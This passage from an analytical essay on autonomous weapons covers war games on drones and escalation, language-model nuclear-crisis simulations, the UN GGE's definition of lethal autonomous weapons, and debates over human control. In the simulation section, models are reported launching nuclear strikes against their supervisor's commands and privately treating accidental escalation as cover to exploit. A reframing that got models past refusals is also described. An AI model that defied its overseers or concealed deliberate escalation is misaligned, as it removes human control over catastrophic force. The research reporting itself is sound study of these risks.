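Lin-Greenberg made that comparison between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but the uncrewed ones were drones that a human piloted remotely. The 28 participants, who all had military experience, formed seven teams of three to five, and each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a US ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls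 in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team then had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

| What the team did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended an operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
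| Wanted to degrade Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. One of these teams concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

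Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for statistical inference. Still, if the scenario made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that exactly those three would be in the crewed group. The difference is therefore probably real. But because everyone aboard the crewed aircraft died, the games alone cannot show whether the aircraft or the deaths produced it.

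Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about how to respond when a missile shot down an American aircraft. The scenarios varied whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a stronger response for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived.

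The pattern, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint", also fits two real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

This is the best experimental evidence against premise 1, but the games did not test any of the three misperceptions, because the players knew that Katunia had fired and what it had hit. They tested how much a loss matters to the side that suffers it. The result probably applies to an autonomous patrol boat that an enemy sinks. It is much weaker evidence about an autonomous boat that opens fire by mistake, because that may kill the other side's sailors, and the other side would then feel the anger that Lin-Greenberg observed over a lost crew.

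The games also ended after one move. No one played Katunia, so it could not respond, and a restrained answer counted as a good outcome even if it would have encouraged Katunia to fire again. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if there was another attack, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger reaction, particularly from a state with few drones.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran survey experiments with American national security practitioners to test whether AI affects decisions in a crisis between states. According to the Cato Institute's summary, it did, whether friendly or rival forces were using it. This is closer to misperception than the drone games are, because it concerns how officials interpret a machine's actions or the information it supplies. If officials respond differently to the same act when they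 know AI was involved, a wrong belief about AI's involvement can lead them to the wrong response. Governments might also have a motive to blame a machine for something they ordered. A survey can detect such an effect in individual judgements, but it leaves out the arguments between colleagues that shaped the teams' plans in the drone games.

### Language models as national leaders

More recently, researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model reads a description of the crisis and writes a decision, usually with reasons. These simulations test AI as an adviser or decision-maker. The software on an autonomous weapon typically has a much narrower job, such as recognising a vehicle and steering towards it, and does not assess a rival's credibility.

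In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested five language models by putting them in charge of simulated countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Better reasoning ability did not eliminate this behaviour, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

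Neither result shows whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Changes in how the scenario was framed also strongly affected the models, and they failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents.

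Those models are now several generations old. Payne, of King's College London, tested the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

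On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne scored the options from minus 95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from an alert upwards. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

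### How well the models read each other

The predictions in Payne's study, which directly measure misperceived intentions, are more useful for premise 1 than the escalation figures. On Payne's scale, the step from nuclear posturing to the first use of tactical weapons is 275 points.

| Model making the prediction | Average error (points) | Average error when it underestimated its opponent | Overall tendency |
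|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 172 | Overestimated by 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 135 | Underestimated by 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 179 | Overestimated by 55 |

The sizes of these errors depend on how Payne spaced the scale, so they are only a rough guide. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won three quarters of its games. Its opponents had often identified the danger, but they still predicted restraint.

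In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted that it would commit all its conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign against military targets. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier moves, but the approaching deadline made those moves a poor guide to what it would do next. Human intelligence services can make the same mistake about a government that has run out of time. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details.

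Payne also designed the games so that a player could mistake an accident for a deliberate choice. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible learned that this was an accident, while its opponent saw the resulting action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, an accident escalated a less severe action by GPT-5.2 to that level, and in the third Gemini chose it deliberately.

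In their private reasoning, the models sometimes treated their own accidental escalation as an opportunity rather than a problem to correct. In one case Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A government could be tempted to do the same after one of its autonomous weapons misfired. Its rival would then have reason to doubt any later claim of an accident, even a true one.

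However, the number of accidents reflects the game's rules, which gave each nuclear-level action a 10 per cent risk of one. A game with thirteen such actions would have at least one accident about three times in four, a rate no armed force would knowingly accept. The rules also allowed accidents only to make matters worse, whereas a real malfunction might stop a weapon from firing. The games without accidents cannot serve as a comparison group, because accidents affected only nuclear-level actions and calmer games therefore had fewer chances of one.

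### Disputes over why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models escalate because of their training data. The public literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with relatively little on how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and say more about their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore take the threats more literally than the officials who made them.

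League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect instead that the design of the games causes the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis, played by AI, between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war, though they staged some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the last version, League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

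Payne's rules also rewarded the models for escalating. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A human player who understood those rules might also have escalated quickly. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in its goals and in having no fixed menu of moves. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

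Wording can also change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision as adviser to the only nuclear-armed side in a dispute. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. The researchers had made launching the winning move, so a model that chose it had solved the puzzle correctly, which may not show how it would judge a real crisis.

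The escalation rates in these simulations therefore cannot serve as estimates for real crises, and even less for autonomous weapons. Two narrower findings are more likely to apply outside the simulations. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines showed that a system that is restrained in one setting may not be in another, so peacetime patrols may reveal little about how a weapon will act in a crisis. The outcome also depends on which systems face each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. Each pairing played only one game, but the contrast supports Altmann and Sauer's concern that nobody can test rival swarms against each other beforehand.

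### Whether unmanned systems restrain or drive escalation

RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's examined different stages of a crisis, so their results may not conflict. In RAND's, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation. In Lin-Greenberg's, people had half an hour to discuss a machine that had already been lost, and the use of drones kept their response mild. The results can both be true if machines make people calmer about losses but also leave them less time to prevent a clash.

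The two studies agree more closely on deterrence. RAND concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest why. If officers will not go to war over a Predator, a rival may realize this and shoot down more of them. Lin-Greenberg reports another war game that supports this. A crewed ship in disputed waters makes a strong response more likely than an uncrewed one does, because it puts lives at stake. But RAND also found that allies might not see a switch to unmanned systems as a weaker commitment to their security.

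The experiments do not measure how much more often governments would use force if they had drones. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that drones can make a government think force carries little risk. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states may use drones more often than crewed aircraft.

On this evidence, premise 1 is weakest when an autonomous system is attacked and strongest when it fires without a clear order. A ship's captain who loses an uncrewed boat has no casualties to avenge and has time to ask for instructions. If the boat kills foreign sailors, their government has to decide whether someone ordered the attack. Only Payne's simulation included that uncertainty, and its players were language models.

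The lack of real stakes affects some of these results more than others. Lin-Greenberg notes that people may take more risks in a game than in life. That would make all seven teams too aggressive, but it would not by itself explain why the teams that lost a drone held back. The comparison between teams is therefore more reliable than the absolute level of aggression. Payne's 95 per cent is an absolute level, with no human players for comparison. Lin-Greenberg's participants were all working from an American point of view. Chinese or Russian officers might value a lost drone differently, and a limit on autonomous weapons would have to work for them as well.

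### The effect of an arms control measure

None of these studies compared a crisis under an arms control agreement with the same crisis without one. The CSIS games came closest because they varied what players knew about a rival's AI, which a transparency measure might provide, but they did not test an agreement to share that knowledge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms control scenarios, but these can only show how language models respond to such questions, not whether an agreement would keep two governments out of a war.

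Lin-Greenberg's method could be adapted to test how arms control affects decisions in a crisis. Every team would learn that a rival's autonomous vessel had fired on one of its ships. Half the teams would also learn that both countries had agreed to keep such vessels out of the area, or would receive an explanation through an agreed hotline. Teams that knew of a ban might respond more harshly than teams that did not, because they could treat the attack as a deliberate violation.

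Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose an agreement cut the share of teams that recommended a strike from 60 to 40 per cent, a valuable effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 95 teams in each group, or some 760 players at four to a team. Lin-Greenberg had 28. Language models could play hundreds of games in hours, as League and Dawson point out, but the results would apply to human governments only if researchers had first shown that the models react to such agreements as people do.

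## What counts as an autonomous weapon

An agreement to keep autonomous vessels out of disputed waters can reduce tension between two navies only if both agree on which vessels it covers. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on whether negotiators can define the weapons. They got furthest on 4 September 2026, when the GGE adopted its report by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the report gives a "working characterisation" of a lethal autonomous weapon system, a description that states can still change.

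Paragraph 25 defines such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", so as to cause loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, considers this definition a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He thinks it leaves open key questions that will probably come up again in any treaty negotiation.

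### The wording of paragraph 25

The phrase "capable of" widens the characterisation more than any other. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing day, the group's chair stated for the record that these words apply to everything after them and that a system's design purpose is irrelevant. The group had considered but did not adopt wording about design purpose and primary function. So a drone sold as a piloted aircraft still falls within the characterisation if its software can also find and attack targets on its own.

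"Engaging" is the least disputed of the three verbs and means attacking with force. It excludes unarmed machines, including underwater drones that track missile submarines, and software that only recommends targets to an officer.

"Identifying" and "selecting" have been far harder to define. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates. It can mean detecting an object, recognising the specific target an operator chose, matching an object against a stored profile, drawing up that profile before launch, or judging that the object is a lawful target. Because people draw up the profile, even a highly autonomous weapon does not do all the identifying itself.

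States also disagreed over whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or". In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target, which made autonomy in one function enough. A draft of November 2024 put "and/or" between the first two verbs, and a draft of May 2025 dropped "identify". The version of December 2025 restored it and joined all three with "and", as the final text does. States that wanted "and" feared that anything looser would cover weapons they already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. Their opponents objected that if selecting a target means giving final approval, a weapon would fall outside the characterisation even when an officer approved whatever the machine proposed without looking. Sari would return to "select and engage", treat identification as part of selection, and ask which tasks people perform before launch and which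 they leave to the machine. That is a better test than a list of verbs, because people and software share these tasks in every weapon of practical interest.

The group added a reference to loss of life to the main sentence in its last week. On 31 August South Korea suggested the words "with lethal force". The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. On the chair's reading, a weapon that can kill counts even if it only wrecks an empty lorry in a particular attack, but a weapon that cannot kill anyone seems not to count. That suits a humanitarian treaty, but an autonomous weapon that disabled only unmanned satellites could blind a nuclear-armed state without hurting anybody.

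A subparagraph mostly determines how much a person must do to count as intervening. A system falls outside the characterisation when the people who plan or carry out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets", but not when they only choose a category of targets in advance. The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick every target in the group. The chair kept the original wording and explained that it refers to a group the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation.

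Suppose an officer has located a company of ten tanks and sends a drone to attack it, leaving the drone to pick one of the ten. On the chair's explanation, the system falls outside the characterisation. If the officer sends the same drone against any tank in the same valley, the system falls inside it. The drone may behave identically in both cases. The classification depends on what the officer knew and decided, which a rival cannot see by watching the drone.

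Ireland called this exclusion a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it goes. By the time it arrives, a tank company may have moved off and a column of refugees taken its place. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, but the chair's closing explanation included no time limit.

### The American and Chinese definitions

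The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by its operator. The weapon need not be lethal. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers or users intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The American classification therefore depends partly on intention, whereas the GGE's depends on capability. A drone with a hunting mode that its owner does not intend to use could be semi-autonomous under the directive, but under paragraph 25 its owner would have to show that people had chosen the target in each attack. A broad definition does little to constrain the Pentagon, since the directive bans nothing.

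In a working paper, China (2022) separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it would prohibit, from acceptable ones. It listed five features of the unacceptable class:

- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions and targets
- evolution through interaction with its surroundings

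China had proposed most of this by April 2018, including the condition that the weapon cannot be stopped, according to a report at the time in Lawfare, an American website on national security law. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum interprets the ban as covering only weapons that have all five features. On that reading, a state could keep almost any weapon by fitting it with an off switch.

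The definition of an autonomous weapon largely determines what a ban would do. A treaty that banned everything in paragraph 25 would require the United States and more than twenty other countries to give up the Phalanx gun. A ban on China's unacceptable class would probably not affect any country's arsenal, because no army wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills at random. A broad definition is tolerable only with a two-tier approach, which the GGE's drafts take.

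China's approach has some merit, because the major powers might accept a narrow ban and China would still require appropriate human involvement in weapons the ban doesn't cover. But China says it will support a binding treaty only when conditions are ripe, by which it means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Ireland argued in August that it is futile to seek a definition without loopholes before negotiations start. Ireland is probably right about rules that protect civilians, since negotiators can tighten the wording as they go. Vague wording is riskier between rival navies. If they read a clause differently, a patrol that one side considers lawful will look to the other like a deliberate violation, and the agreement will become a new source of misperception.

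### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to weapons that armed forces already have or could assemble.

| Case | GGE's paragraph 25 | US directive | China's "unacceptable" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Inside, since it can shoot down crewed aircraft | Autonomous | Outside, since the crew can switch it off |
| Harpy munition hunting radars | Inside | Autonomous | Outside, since it attacks only matching signals |
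| Anti-personnel landmine | Outside, by common understanding | Outside | Outside, but it has most of the features |
| Drone following a tank its pilot chose | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| The same drone choosing any tank in an area | Inside | Autonomous | Outside |
| Kargu-2, if a UN panel described it correctly | Inside, unless operators chose the target | Autonomous | Probably outside |
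| Network of separate sensor, software and launcher | Inside, with unclear edges | Autonomous if no operator steps in | Outside if people can shut it down |

Even the Phalanx's status as an autonomous weapon is debatable. Britain told the GGE in 2018 that the gun detects targets within limits set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a clearer example of an autonomous weapon. Its operators launch it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and dives on a match without human approval.

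Sari excludes mines because they react to whatever sets them off and don't choose between targets. The CCW also has a separate protocol on mines. Yet a plain anti-personnel mine comes closer to meeting China's list than any drone does. It is lethal, nobody controls it or can call it off after it is laid, and it kills whoever steps on it. It lacks only the ability to evolve. A sea mine that compared engine noise with stored signatures and released a torpedo when they matched would be much harder to exclude from paragraph 25, because it would select its target.

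Whether a drone used in Ukraine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its mission. Drones that only finish an attack on a target their pilot chose fall outside the GGE characterisation. Ukraine's position is that a human takes every decision to strike. If the Hornet can select trucks itself, it would still fall outside the characterisation when a human had chosen a particular truck or convoy, but not when the order was to hit trucks along a stretch of road. A lawyer would therefore need the orders for each flight to classify the thousands of Hornets that Ukraine has fired.

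A weapon must do more than steer itself to count as autonomous in this sense. In February 2026 the United States used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, against Iran. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the drone as navigating autonomously towards a target and exploding on impact. If planners had fixed the target before launch, the drone navigated to it without selecting it.

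In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had been among the weapons used against retreating forces in Libya a year earlier. The panel said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the munition carried out the whole targeting process on board, from developing a target to validating it. Paragraph 25 requires less, only that a weapon match objects to a profile and attack them. But knowing what the Kargu-2 can do does not establish how its operators used it that day. Wreckage might reveal the camera and the processor without showing whether someone had chosen the target.

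The phrase "operating together" is hardest to apply to networks. A radar on a ship, targeting software in a command post and a missile launcher on the coast might together find and attack a target, though none could do so alone. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean necessary for the weapon to work. On that reading, a military weather station that helps a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. He adds that sensors might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. By the same logic, a radar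 that also gives warning of nuclear attack could count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever it fed data to one, and no nuclear power is likely to accept limits on that radar.

### A function that software can switch on

These cases are hard to classify because autonomy is a way of operating, which a weapon often uses only some of the time. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known air-defence radar homes in on a target that people selected. If the crew widens the search so that the same missile, unmodified, can attack any radar of that type in an area, Sari notes, it moves into the same middle ground as the Harpy.

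The same drone can become an autonomous weapon during a flight. Suppose a treaty prohibited autonomous attacks on vehicles. A pilot marks a tank, and a minute later jamming cuts the link, but the software keeps following the tank. An attack would still be lawful because the pilot chose the target. A minute after that, smoke hides the tank, and the software locks onto the nearest vehicle that fits its profile. Attacking this vehicle would violate the treaty because the software selected it without human input.

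Treaties can cap the tonnage of warships or the number of missiles because states cannot build more of them quickly. But a software update could make thousands of piloted drones autonomous within hours, and another could reverse the change before an inspector arrived. A cap on autonomous drones would therefore either cover every drone that could run the software, including most of the drones in Ukraine, or cover very little. Military planners would also have to assume that a rival's drones would be autonomous in a war, regardless of their peacetime settings, because what the rival could gain by striking first depends on what its drones can do at the time of the attack.

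According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates argue that the human judgement a weapon needs differs by system, by mission and even by function within a single weapon, so no fixed standard can fit them all. Advocates of a treaty can accept that these needs differ and argue that its rules should govern how armed forces use autonomy.

### Limits on targets, areas and effects

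In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, suggests basing rules on target profiles, the sets of conditions under which weapons will apply force. Any system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs such a profile, and a treaty could restrict these profiles. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon whose profile represents people, or that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger. The second part echoes the CCW's definition of a mine, which gives it a legal history that the term "selecting" lacks.

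The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. It would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander could apply a limit of two hours, ten square kilometres and three attacks to a Harpy or an armed boat without defining "identify". Armed forces have long kept to similar limits in practice, using autonomous weapons mainly against military equipment and away from civilians, but ICRC (2026) warns that they are loosening these limits.

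Rules on targets can conflict with strategic stability, however. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This limit makes sense for protecting civilians, since a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be carrying commuters when the weapon arrives. But missiles, radars and warships include the forces whose sudden loss would most alarm a nuclear-armed state. A stability agreement would need its own list of forbidden targets, with early-warning radars and missile submarines near the top, and that list would have to be compatible with the ICRC's list of permitted targets.

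Limits on use also leave the weapons in place. Such limits can prevent a stray attack during a tense patrol, but a government that decides on war can lift them with an order, so they do less to reduce the advantage of striking first. A cruder rule would work better for some purposes. Two navies could agree to keep all armed uncrewed vessels out of a strait, whatever software the vessels carry. This would also exclude remotely piloted boats that cause little concern, but neither navy would have to find out what the other's software was doing.

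## Human control over the use of force

Negotiators who cannot agree on which weapons to limit may still agree on what people must do when they use one. Almost every government says that humans should stay in charge. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law. But in the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia also says that each state should choose its own forms of control, which would allow a state to count almost any procedure as human control.

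### Three competing formulas

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. "Meaningful" is meant to rule out an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him. Supporters generally want users to know what a weapon will do, where and for how long, and to be able to intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' understanding of a system's workings as a key component. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, and some of its advocates would accept another term. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, whatever term the text uses.

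The United States has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. In a 2018 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, it explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. According to the Lieber Institute, a defensive system against drones, for example, may need less human input during an attack than a munition loitering over a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

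The GGE's drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two ideas that Pakistan had distinguished in 2025. Judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for air-defence radars for six hours, and its radio link fails after the first hour. She had good intelligence that the valley was empty of civilians, so she has shown judgement and care, but whether she has control depends on what the munition can still do. Pakistan made this objection to the American approach in September, according to the United Nations transcript. If care is enough, a diligent commander meets the requirement whatever her weapon can do. Pakistan's point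 is strong when applied to relations between rivals, because the commander's diligence will matter little to a government whose radar station has just been destroyed.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

People can control an autonomous weapon in three main ways, and a single weapon may combine them. A weapon that always waits for a person to approve its target would fall outside the GGE's characterisation of autonomous weapons, but a state could still require its forces to approve targets when they use a more capable weapon.

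| Form of control | What the person does | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Confirms the target before the weapon fires | A working link and time to check | The operator approves without checking |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and stops an attack that looks wrong | A working link and fast reactions | The attack is over before the operator objects |
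| Limits set in advance | Fixes the target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Good information and software that obeys the limits | Conditions change after launch |

Requiring an operator to approve each attack takes the most labour. An operator who spends ten seconds on each of 100 drones needs almost 17 minutes. A veto allows one person to supervise more weapons, but attacks then go ahead unless the operator stops them. Singapore argued in September that neither works well for air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a human has no time to intervene meaningfully.

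Much of the legal argument concerns whether limits set in advance are enough. The ICRC told the group that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Canada similarly held that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Norway accepted this but worried about wording that might make a judgement before launch sufficient in every case. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which may mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change.

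Limits also leave some uncertainty. In a 2019 statement, iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, pointed out that confining a weapon to a "box" in time and space can reduce the harm it does but does not make it more predictable inside the box. Still, a cap of three attacks means at most three mistaken attacks, provided the software enforces the cap. Approval and supervision set no such maximum, because an inattentive operator can keep making the same mistake.

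### How the GGE's text changed

A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025, the text instead stated that such judgement and control are needed and listed measures that states "should" take. The chair also moved the wording on human control from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. Governments that considered human control a new legal standard now had more reason to resist it.

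In the table below, the December column comes from the GGE on LAWS draft. The other columns rely mainly on *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 that compares the June draft with the final report.

| Provision | December 2025 | Mid-2026 | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
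| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Included | Removed |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Included | Included | Removed |
| Human authority over significant changes to the mission | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Absent | Included | Removed |
| No making or stockpiling of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included | Included | Removed |

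The rule on military targets was dropped earlier. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but the ICRC noted in August that the July draft no longer had this limit.

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia led the effort to weaken the text in the last 15 hours of the talks. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises the story for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Three anonymous sources told the Post that each country brought about ten legal experts to a meeting held with the cameras off and civil society observers outside. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deletions included references to predictable and reliable operation, ethical considerations and human review of targets chosen by AI. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

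The public record fits part of this account, but some of the cuts came earlier and other states wanted them too. The chair had removed the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling by the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The limit on the number of attacks had been dropped from his proposed wording earlier in the week. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but wanted the limit restored because it gave commanders concrete guidance. The cut to human authority over the mission apparently came very late. The transcript shows that Turkey was still explaining its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters on the last afternoon.

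In the open sessions, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied with definitions already familiar in AI and robotics. Traceability, for example, means recording and preserving what went into a system and what it did, so that people can reconstruct events. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

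Israel opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects because the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available, and surprises are common in battle. The United States considered the ban redundant, since another clause already required lawful use. Austria found these objections hard to understand, because the ban had been in the drafts for a long time without complaint.

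Delegations disagreed over changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel said the old order could lead people to read the phrase as requiring continuous human control. Britain preferred the new order because armed forces also rely on controls built into equipment and procedures. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. Turkey stated for the record that the new phrase created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control.

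The loss of traceability probably matters more for stability than the word order. A government whose drone has fired by mistake needs evidence to persuade its rival that it was a mistake, and a reliable log would be part of that evidence. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nonetheless considers the adopted text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

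### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy contains several safeguards that the United States reportedly helped to remove in Geneva. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link must not select new targets by itself. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Exemptions include some supervised defences against missiles.

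American diplomats can defend this difference. According to the Lieber Institute, they argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters and that a fixed standard would handicap forces facing adversaries who ignore it. A domestic directive also lets the Pentagon grant exceptions. According to Yu, the update ordered in June 2026 missed its 90-day deadline and had not appeared by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest published policy at that point.

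### Whether people in control actually control

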